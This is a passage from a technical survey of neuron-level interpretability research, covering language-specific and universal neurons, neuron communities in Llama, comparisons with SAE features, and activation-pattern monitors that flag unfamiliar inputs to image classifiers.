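If these neurons are central to a model's ability in a language, adjusting them might improve cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies what it has learned in English to languages with less training data. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on tasks in English, then tested them in other languages while fixing the tested language's neurons at their mean, at zero, or at a high or low value.

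One task was XNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Fixing Llama's LAPE neurons at their mean activation changed accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. Results were erratic on XQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a passage. The share of Chinese answers that were exactly right fell from 56% to 10% when LAPE was used to choose the neurons, but rose to 61% with a different rule. Fine-tuning only the language neurons in the feed-forward layers didn't help either, as it worked about as well as fine-tuning random ones.

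Mondal and colleagues also conclude that setting the neurons to zero raises perplexity without much reducing task performance. Their results support this for XNLI but not for XQuAD, where zeroing Llama's LAPE neurons reduced the share of exact answers from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi.

Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, report a similar failure for Yami, the language of an ethnic group of about 5,000 people in Taiwan. They fine-tuned nine models to translate between Yami and Chinese. In one version they trained only the LAPE neurons in the feed-forward layers, and in another only an equal number of random neurons. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In the cleanest comparison, the LAPE version scored 0.29 points higher, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24, which is no clear advantage. Unrestricted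 fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning only the LAPE neurons.

Both versions also trained the attention layers, which may account for most of the improvement and hide a difference between the sets of neurons. Hsieh and Lian accept that a null result from nine models doesn't show that the two sets are equally good.

These failures don't contradict the ablations, because a part can be necessary for an ability without being a good place to improve it. Tang and colleagues were able to steer LLaMA-2 into Indonesian because it could already write Indonesian but was answering in the wrong language. A model trained on very little Yami lacks the vocabulary and grammar, and increasing the activation of its existing neurons won't supply them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether these neurons are "the key to multilingual capabilities", as Tang and colleagues' subtitle puts it, or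 mainly control which language the model uses.

Hsieh and Lian raise the related possibility that LAPE selects neurons that mark which language is present rather than neurons that help to translate it. Their experiments neither confirm this nor rule it out. Transfer may also depend on neurons that several languages share. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes two types of neuron that move a model's internal representations between language-specific regions and a shared region. Most neurons of one type are not specific to any language.

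### Are selective units important?

Researchers had already asked this question about image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective a unit is for one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. Most of the networks were convolutional, meaning each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, so the researchers averaged its activation over positions.

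They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on the larger ImageNet collection, selective units were also no more important than others.

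This test uses the loss over all classes, which can hide serious damage to one class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues measured the damage to the worst-affected class instead. Selectivity then had a weak but significant correlation with the damage, with an absolute value of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

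Redundancy is another problem, because removing one of several similar units may do nothing. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues got the same result as Morcos when they ablated single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they ablated many together. Single-neuron effects can also be too small to measure reliably. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, importance scores from two halves of the data had a rank correlation of only 0.059, and selectivity can't be expected to predict scores that inconsistent.

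Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation altogether. They added a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

Training reduces selectivity when α is negative and increases it when α is positive. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an ordinary network had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network, and it fell when selectivity went below about 0.10. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and a high α reduced it to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

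The penalty could simply move selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective linear combinations. These also became less selective overall, but their selectivity stayed about the same in the last two convolutional layers, which makes sense because the output has to separate the classes.

The experiment shows that these networks can classify images well without highly selective units. Selective units may still be useful in an ordinary network, since a network trained under the penalty may solve the task differently. The importance of selectivity may also change during training. Leavitt and Morcos applied the penalty from the start in nearly all their runs, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) points out that they hardly examined this possibility.

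Later tests on language models have mostly found that selective neurons do matter. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested GPT-2 on words with two meanings, such as "bank", and found that it distinguished the meanings 73% of the time. Ablating neurons selective for one meaning reduced this by 8 percentage points, while ablating neurons that responded equally to both reduced it by less than 1. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling the 1.1% of neurons most closely tied to grammatical categories changed the category of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random neurons.

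*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even clearer separation in six models. Ablating the neurons most important for one linguistic task reduced performance on other linguistic tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks such as arithmetic or social reasoning by less than 0.5%. However, the researchers chose these neurons by their estimated effect on the output, so the result doesn't test whether selective firing predicts importance.

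The results differ from those of Morcos and colleagues largely because the language-model experiments ablate whole groups of neurons and measure the damage on the language for which those neurons fire most. Suppose that switching off 1,000 French neurons raises the loss by 0.7 on French and not at all on six other languages. The average increase over the seven languages is only 0.1, or about 0.0001 per neuron. A test of single neurons on the mixed text would detect no effect. Selectivity can therefore be a good guide to what a group of neurons affects without showing how much any one of them matters overall.

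Even the effect of a group of selective neurons can change with the size of the model. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers and looked for neurons selective for parts of an event, such as who did something or when. Neurons selective for the person or thing acting were important in the smaller models but interfered with the task in the larger ones. Neurons selective for time mattered at every size.

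### When the strongest examples mislead

Researchers often label a unit by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an earlier Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using four collections of sentences. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the final layer's output for a marker at the start of each sentence, not feed-forward neurons.

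The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. The top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have reached a convincing but wrong explanation of the neuron.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. However, a neuron's pattern changed with the collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions in the activation space also produced patterns in 82% of cases, so finding a pattern isn't evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

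Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotators' errors, but mainly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in each come from different clusters. As a result, the top sentences from two collections can differ even when they activate a neuron about equally strongly. The ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in 38% of the comparisons between collections.

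They advise checking any interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly does this by confirming that each neuron's top examples come from at least two sources. It also acknowledges that a neuron could have another meaning in kinds of text missing from its top examples.

LAPE is less vulnerable because it uses all tokens rather than only the strongest examples, but it measures firing rates only on Wikipedia. French and Japanese Wikipedia differ in subject matter as well as language, so a neuron that responds to a topic could look like a language neuron. The 2026 comparison with LAPE also measured damage on FLORES+, which contains the same sentences translated into every language, and the damage was still concentrated in the target language. Differences in topic therefore can't explain the effect of these groups of neurons, although they may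 explain why LAPE selected some individual neurons that mattered little.

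## Correlated neurons across and within language models

Tang and colleagues had to choose which languages to compare before they could find language neurons. Finding correlated neurons requires no labels, because a program can compare the activations of every pair of neurons on ordinary text and list the pairs that become more and less active together. A strong correlation between neurons in different models suggests that separate training runs produced much the same neuron. Within one model, it may mean that the neurons work together.

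### Matching neurons between models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that reappear when a model is retrained from a different random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through each of five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their seeds. They calculated the Pearson correlation between every neuron in the first model and every neuron in the other four. For each neuron in the first model, they kept the highest correlation in each of the other four.

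A neuron's high correlation with its best match in another model doesn't prove that the two are counterparts. Models trained on the same text learn much of the same information, so almost any mixture of neurons in one model correlates somewhat with something in another, and the best of 98,304 candidates will correlate more than most. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a baseline by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation. The resulting mixtures carry the same information as the layer, but none is a single neuron.

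The excess correlation of neuron i is the average advantage of real neurons over these mixtures:

excess_i = (1/4) Σ_m [ max_j r(i, j) − max_k r(i, k) ]

The sum is over the four other models m, j indexes the neurons of model m, and k indexes its mixtures. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four models have an average correlation of 0.75. If the best mixtures average only 0.20, the excess is 0.55, so the other models each have a single neuron for this signal. If they average 0.60, the excess is 0.15, so the other models contain the information, but it isn't particularly tied to one neuron.

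Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) exceeded this threshold, compared with 1.26% of neurons in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They suggested that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of feed-forward neurons.

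A universal neuron usually had a good match in all four models. Its correlation with its best match in each model varied by 0.105 on average between the highest and lowest of the four. The matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

### What the universal neurons do

Universal neurons fire less often than others in their layer. Their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very high, as one would expect from a neuron that responds to one specific thing. The pre-activations of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve.

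To sort the universal neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic yes/no labels for tokens, such as whether a token contains a digit. They then measured how much of a neuron's variance each label explains:

1 − [ (1 − β) σ²_no + β σ²_yes ] / σ²

Here β is the share of tokens with the label, σ² is the variance of the neuron's activation over all tokens, and the other two are its variances over the tokens without and with the label, respectively. A neuron that outputs 5 on every comma and 0 on everything else scores 1 for the label "comma". One whose activation doesn't depend on whether the token is a comma scores about 0.

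| Family | What the neuron responds to | Where or how often |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | One letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | Found for 18 of 26 letters |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Mostly layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's place in the text | Mostly layers 0 to 2 |
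| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout the network |
| Semantic | A topic, such as medicine or places in Canada | Harder to detect automatically |

The unigram and position neurons resemble the token detectors and positional neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT, even though GPT-2 uses GELU and OPT uses ReLU.

In the later layers, almost all universal neurons directly raise or lower the scores of a related set of tokens. Activations alone can be misleading about which of the two a neuron does. For example, the output weights of one group of neurons make years such as "1970" less likely, but these neurons fire far more often when the next token really is a year, so recordings alone would suggest that they predict years. Gurnee and colleagues think that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that the model combines them with neurons that promote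 years to get a better-calibrated estimate.

One neuron in the last layer has large weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model ranks highest. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, the order of the tokens stayed mostly the same, but the prediction became less certain. The neuron does this by increasing the norm of the residual stream before the final normalisation. The pair of SAE features that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues ablated in Gemma seems to work the same way.

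GPT-2 medium also has many near-duplicates among its universal neurons, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, although one neuron with larger output weights could apparently do the work of several. Part of the reason may be weight decay, which penalises the square of each weight. Two output weights of 1 add 2 to the penalty, while a single weight of 2 adds 4, although a second neuron also needs input weights, which add to the penalty too. However, Gurnee and colleagues found few neurons with nearly identical weights. They think it more likely that the apparent duplicates respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones, or that their errors are partly independent and average out.

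### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied when such neurons appear. They compared five GPT-2 small models on 5 million tokens at three points in training. The table shows the share of neurons that counted as universal at three thresholds for excess correlation:

| Training steps | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
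|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

The share of universal neurons grew by about a fifth between the first checkpoint and the last, whereas lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplied it by almost five. Comparing universality over time at a fixed threshold is therefore safer than quoting one percentage as a property of the model. The first checkpoint came a quarter of the way through training, so the data don't show how early most of these neurons formed.

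More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the middle layers. If the labels had been assigned at random at each checkpoint, about 5% would have persisted.

Nandan and colleagues then set the universal neurons to zero. This substantially increased the loss and the KL divergence from the original predictions, with the largest effect in the first layer. They also report that ablating "all non-universal neurons" changed the predictions very little. GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, of which about 2,100 were universal at the last checkpoint. Taken literally, the result would mean that the model worked almost normally without the other 34,800 or so, which would be very surprising.

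The description of the method calls the comparison group "control (non-universal)" neurons, which could also mean only a sample of the non-universal neurons, perhaps of the same size as the universal group. Nandan and colleagues don't give the size of either group. If the groups were equal, the result would show that a universal neuron matters more than an average one, but not that the rest of the network is dispensable. The ablation of matched neurons in Pythia-160M, reported in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, supports this weaker conclusion because its control group was the same size as the matched group.

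### From firing together to influencing together

Two neurons in the same model can fire together on every French text because both respond to French, even if neither affects the next token. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for neurons that are influential on the same prompts, which could be called co-attribution.

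They ran more than 10 million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the main collection was educational web text, and the rest was Wikipedia and mathematics. At the last token of each prompt x, they scored every feed-forward neuron by

a = | h · ∂ log p(ŷ | x) / ∂h |

where h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the token that the model considers most likely to come next. The derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to the neuron. Multiplying it by h gives an estimate of how much the log probability would change if the neuron dropped to zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 scores 0.6, so switching it off should multiply the token's probability by about e^(−0.6), or 0.55. A neuron with an activation of 10 and a derivative of 0.001 scores only 0.01, although it is far more active.

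This is only a linear estimate, so Shilov and colleagues checked it against neurons in layer 18 that earlier research had linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekday calculations.

For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. Then, for every pair of neurons, they counted the prompts for which both were kept.

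### Correcting for popular neurons

Raw counts favour neurons that are influential on many prompts, since these will often coincide by accident. Suppose neuron A is influential on 10,000 of 10 million prompts and neuron B on 5,000. If they were unrelated, the expected number of coincidences would be

10,000 × 5,000 / 10,000,000 = 5

Shilov and colleagues turn the difference between the actual and the expected count into a z-score, which measures it in standard deviations. A count of rare, independent events approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If A and B coincide 60 times, this approximation gives

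z = (60 − 5) / √5 ≈ 24.6

Two other neurons, each influential on a million prompts, might both be influential on 100,300 of the same prompts. Chance alone would produce 100,000 such coincidences, with a standard deviation of about 316, so z is 0.95. This pair coincides over a thousand times as often as A and B but shows no sign of a connection.

A pair had to have a z-score of at least 8. This is much stricter than the usual statistical thresholds, but the first 30 layers contain about 430,000 neurons, which form about 92 billion pairs. If the scores of unrelated pairs followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would let through more than 100 million of them.

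The pair also had to coincide at least five times, so that a single chance coincidence would not count as a link. Two neurons that are each influential on 100 prompts would coincide 0.001 times on average by chance, so even one coincidence would give a z-score of about 32.

### Dividing the network into groups

The remaining pairs form a graph in which neurons are points and the z-scores are the strengths of the links. Shilov and colleagues divided it with the Leiden algorithm, which moves points between groups to increase a total score. In the version they used, each group contributes

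(sum of its link strengths) − γ × (number of pairs in the group)

so a neuron joins a group only if its links to the members are worth more than γ each on average.

Suppose the link between neurons A and B has a strength of 300, the link between A and C has 100, and the link between B and C has 60. Adding C to the group containing A and B contributes 160 in link strength but incurs a penalty of 2γ. C therefore joins at γ = 64, where the penalty is 128, but not at γ = 128, where it is 256. At γ = 512, even A and B separate. No single value of γ suits every behaviour, so Shilov and colleagues used six values between 32 and 1,024 and pooled the resulting groups, which they call communities. They discarded communities with more than 128 neurons.

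They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, defined as those among the five most influential in their layer on over 20% of prompts. These neurons would otherwise appear in explanations of almost everything.

### Three causal tests

A link in the graph shows that two neurons tend to be influential together, and a cluster of links could still be an accident of the data. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested the communities by ablation on another 10 million or so prompts. Each test switches off neurons in some or all of the community's layers, at the last token only, and measures the KL divergence from the original prediction:

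| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The third test is needed because some layers contribute little to a given prediction. In such layers, any group of neurons would look sufficient, since switching off the rest does no harm to the prediction. A community explains a prompt only if it passes all three tests on the same set of layers.

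### Six neurons for "an"

One community makes the model predict a word that begins with a vowel after the article "an". Its main part consists of six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Removing these neurons changes the model's most likely continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested these six neurons on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts that end in "an", whether or not the community had passed earlier tests on them. Switching off the six neurons produced a median KL divergence of 4.99, while switching off six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. When they kept the six and four always-on neurons but switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

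Some prompts didn't need the community. After "to give you an", for example, the phrase itself makes "example" likely.

To see how each neuron in the community contributes, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 on/off combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts that the community had passed. They kept all other neurons in the six layers off, except the always-on ones.

| Members still working | Average KL divergence |
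|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when it is alone, yet removing it from the full group has almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which the members contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. An experimenter who ablated the six neurons one at a time in this setup would conclude that none of them matters. Similar redundancy complicated the tests of selective units in image classifiers, and neurons that predict hallucinated answers can also substitute for one another when they are correlated.

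Not all communities have this redundancy. Another community copies names from earlier in the prompt, such as a file name. Removing just one of its neurons, in layer 23, raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The links in the graph don't show whether a community's neurons are redundant, because they record only that the neurons are influential on the same prompts.

### How many predictions the communities explain

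At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. This count is generous because it includes prompts where the community explained the contribution of only one layer. A single community explained at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons were enough to explain one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

Some prompts will pass by chance, because a prompt counts if any of thousands of communities succeeds on any set of its layers. Shilov and colleagues estimated how many in a smaller run with a million prompts. They randomly swapped neurons in the same layer between communities, which kept each community's size and layers unchanged. The shuffled communities explained 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. Roughly 3 of the 10 percentage points could come from groups with no special connection between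 their members.

The same run shows why co-attribution was the better choice:

| How neurons were scored before grouping | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Size of activation alone | 2.72% |
| Activation relative to the neuron's usual level | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Groups based on activations alone did no better than the shuffled groups. The shuffled groups had an advantage, since they still consisted of influential neurons, though in the wrong combinations. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to expect that neurons with the highest activations on the same prompts will work together as a group.

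A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities by what they appear to do. It assigned 42.3% of them to common phrases such as "each other" and only 2.9% to grammar. The grammar communities still covered 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained, because rules such as using "an" before a vowel apply so often. Other communities help with multiplication, closing brackets or lowering the probability of a particular word. Shilov and colleagues warn that some of the labels may be wrong or too broad.

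Nearly 90% of prompts remain unexplained. Some predictions may depend on too many neurons for a small group to explain them. The method could also have missed groups. It covers only the last token, so it can't link a neuron that responds to the first number in a sum to one that adds the numbers up several tokens later. For each value of γ, it also puts every neuron in exactly one group, although a neuron may take part in several behaviours. The results also depend on the choice of texts, and frequent behaviours are easier to detect than rare ones. The 10.3% therefore isn't an upper limit on what small groups of neurons can explain.

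### Are neurons as useful as SAE features?

Gurnee and colleagues took the scarcity of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. Many researchers shared this view, which is one reason they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) by measuring how many neurons or SAE features are needed to account for one behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B.

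The behaviour was making a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated influence, kept the top ones and fixed all others at their mean. If m is the gap between the scores of the right and the wrong verb, the faithfulness of the units they kept is

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

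where m_full is the gap in the intact model and m_none is the gap with every unit fixed at its mean. If the gap is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything fixed and 3.6 with only the top units working, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse and fixed only the top units, which should make the gap close to m_none.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, so neurons were about as sparse a basis as SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers had often treated the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output as neurons. Each coordinate is a sum over all the layer's hidden neurons, and switching to the hidden neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

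The second reason was the method of estimating influence. With the usual method, integrated gradients, neurons still came out somewhat less sparse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of SiLU as constants when it calculates gradients. RelP also halves the gradient wherever two values are multiplied, as in a SwiGLU unit, because otherwise their product would be counted twice. For example, if a unit multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, value times gradient is 3 × 2 = 6 for the first factor and 2 × 3 = 6 for the second, which adds up to 12. Halving both gradients brings the total back to 6.

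Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. But subject–verb agreement is a narrow test that uses sentences built from templates, and it measures how few units are needed without testing whether a person could understand them.

Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama trained for conversation for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method identified 257 influential neurons. From these, they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. The example shows that some influential neurons are easy to interpret, but it provides little evidence about the 234 that the researchers didn't select.

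These findings are consistent with the low share of universal neurons, because two models can each rely on small sets of neurons for the same behaviour without the individual neurons matching. The models also differ in architecture, as Llama and Gemma have gated feed-forward layers and GPT-2 doesn't. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may help a model store more features in its neurons while keeping them sparse.

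### Learned features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. A transcoder resembles an SAE but is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. The copies have input and output weights that point in similar directions to the neuron's (a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, they produced 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

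Copies of neurons also account for much of what transcoders learn reliably. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of those were copies. Using about 30 times as many features therefore little more than doubled the number that were reproducible. This helps explain the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in SAEs, although transcoders should be more likely than SAEs to rediscover neurons, because they are trained to imitate the layer that contains them.

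Neurons do worse when the concept is very specific. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the best unit for each phrase activated most strongly on that phrase. The best transcoder feature did so for 75.6% of the phrases, and the best neuron for almost none. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the figure for neurons was 20.1%, probably because such a model has many more neurons.

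At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but at lower activations they responded to a wider mix of things. For example, when Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, and each also responded to unrelated things. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented the colour more cleanly.

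## Alarms for unfamiliar inputs in image classifiers

An image classifier always picks one of the labels it was trained on, even for a picture of something that wasn't in its training data, and it may do so with high confidence. The combination of neurons that fire on an image can be used to check for such unfamiliar inputs without relying on the network's confidence. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) developed a check of this kind in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, with self-driving cars in mind.

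### Storing the familiar patterns

After training, their method runs the training images through the network again and records which neurons in a late layer are on (above zero). It stores these patterns for the correctly classified images, grouped by class. When the network later assigns a new image to a class, the monitor compares the image's pattern with those stored for that class, using the Hamming distance, which is the number of neurons in which two patterns differ. If the new pattern is further than a limit γ from all of that class's patterns, the monitor raises a warning.

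Suppose the layer has six neurons, and the stop signs in the training data produced three patterns: 110010, 110011 and 100010. The network labels a new image as a stop sign, with activations of 2.1, 0.4, 0, 0.3, 1.7 and 0, which give the pattern 110110. This differs from the first stored pattern only in the fourth neuron, so the monitor accepts it at γ = 1. Another image labelled as a stop sign produces 011100. This differs from the stored patterns in four, five and five neurons, so the monitor warns.

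At γ = 0, this monitor accepts only the three stored patterns out of 64 possible. It accepts 16 at γ = 1, 38 at γ = 2 and 56 at γ = 3. Many ordinary images trigger a warning if γ is too low, but raising it too far stops almost all warnings. Cheng and colleagues raise γ step by step on validation images until a warning is reasonably likely to coincide with an error.

Forty neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, so listing all the accepted ones can become impractical. The monitor stores them in a binary decision diagram, which works like a flowchart where each step checks one neuron and each path ends in "accept" or "warn". In the example, if neurons 1 and 2 are on, 3 and 4 are off and 5 is on, the diagram accepts the pattern without checking neuron 6, because 110010 and 110011 are both in the collection. Branches that continue identically share the rest of the diagram. A lookup needs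 at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains.

The diagram also makes it easy to raise γ. Ignoring the first neuron turns 110010 into –10010, where the dash stands for either state. Doing this for each neuron in turn and combining the results gives every pattern within a distance of 1. Repeating the procedure extends the distance to 2.

These diagrams become impractical above roughly 200 neurons. In larger layers, the monitor tracks only the neurons that most influence the class's score, measured by the derivative of the score with respect to each neuron's activation. For the last hidden layer, this derivative is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class.

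### How many warnings were real errors

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on German traffic signs (GTSRB):

| Task | γ | Images with a warning | Warnings that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
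| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The digit network misclassified 119 of the 10,000 validation images (1.19%). At γ = 0, the monitor gave 766 warnings and caught 82 of these errors (69%). At γ = 2, it gave 60 warnings and missed most of the errors, catching 19 (16%). An image flagged at γ = 2 was about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as one picked at random.

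The traffic-sign result is less certain. The monitor covered only stop signs and tracked a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. If the sample was 240 images, which fits the percentages, 54.54% means 6 errors in 11 warnings. With so few warnings, the true share of errors among warnings could be from about 23% to 83%.

Cheng and colleagues stress that every warning is genuine, in the sense that the pattern lies outside the stored region, but the network's answer may still be correct. The share of warnings that coincide with wrong answers will stay the same only if new images resemble the validation images, and the monitor is meant for images that don't.

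Slight changes to an image can also cause false alarms. If a neuron's sum is close to zero, a little noise can switch it on or off. Cheng's *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* deals with this by calculating how far each neuron's value could move if the input changed by a limited amount. For example, if a value of 0.1 could end up anywhere between −0.2 and 0.4, the monitor accepts both "on" and "off" for that neuron. The method can also use more than one bit per neuron to distinguish several ranges of values.

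### Recording more than on and off

An on/off pattern does not distinguish an activation of 0.3 from one of 30. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) describes two monitors that record the values themselves. The box monitor groups each class's activation vectors into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, spanning the lowest to the highest value of every neuron. If a class has two clusters, and a neuron ranges from 1 to 3 in one and from 6 to 8 in the other, a value of 4.5 triggers a warning. However, a single unusual training image can enlarge a box.

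The Gaussian monitor is less sensitive to such outliers. For each neuron and class, it fits a bell curve to the training values and calculates an interval that contains about 95% of them. If 100 neurons were independent, all of them would be inside their intervals for only 0.6% of familiar images (0.95¹⁰⁰). The monitor therefore counts the neurons inside their intervals and warns if there are too few. Because it treats each neuron separately, it can miss unusual combinations of values that are individually normal. Hashemi and colleagues combined the two methods by clustering the vectors first and then calculating intervals within each cluster.

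In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) also used on/off patterns, but took them from convolutional layers, which make up most of a typical image network. They considered Cheng's method too inefficient for modern networks. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which outputs a grid of values. They kept the largest value in each grid and counted the channel as on if that value exceeded a chosen percentile. A layer with 64 channels of 28 × 28 values then produces a pattern of 64 bits instead of 50,176. They compared each new image's pattern directly with every stored training pattern and combined the results from several layers. This took 8 to 15 milliseconds per image on a graphics card.

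A neuron can have an unusual activation that makes no difference to the network's answer. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, therefore combine each activation z with its influence on the decision:

state = σ(α · z · ∂D/∂z), where D = KL(u‖p)

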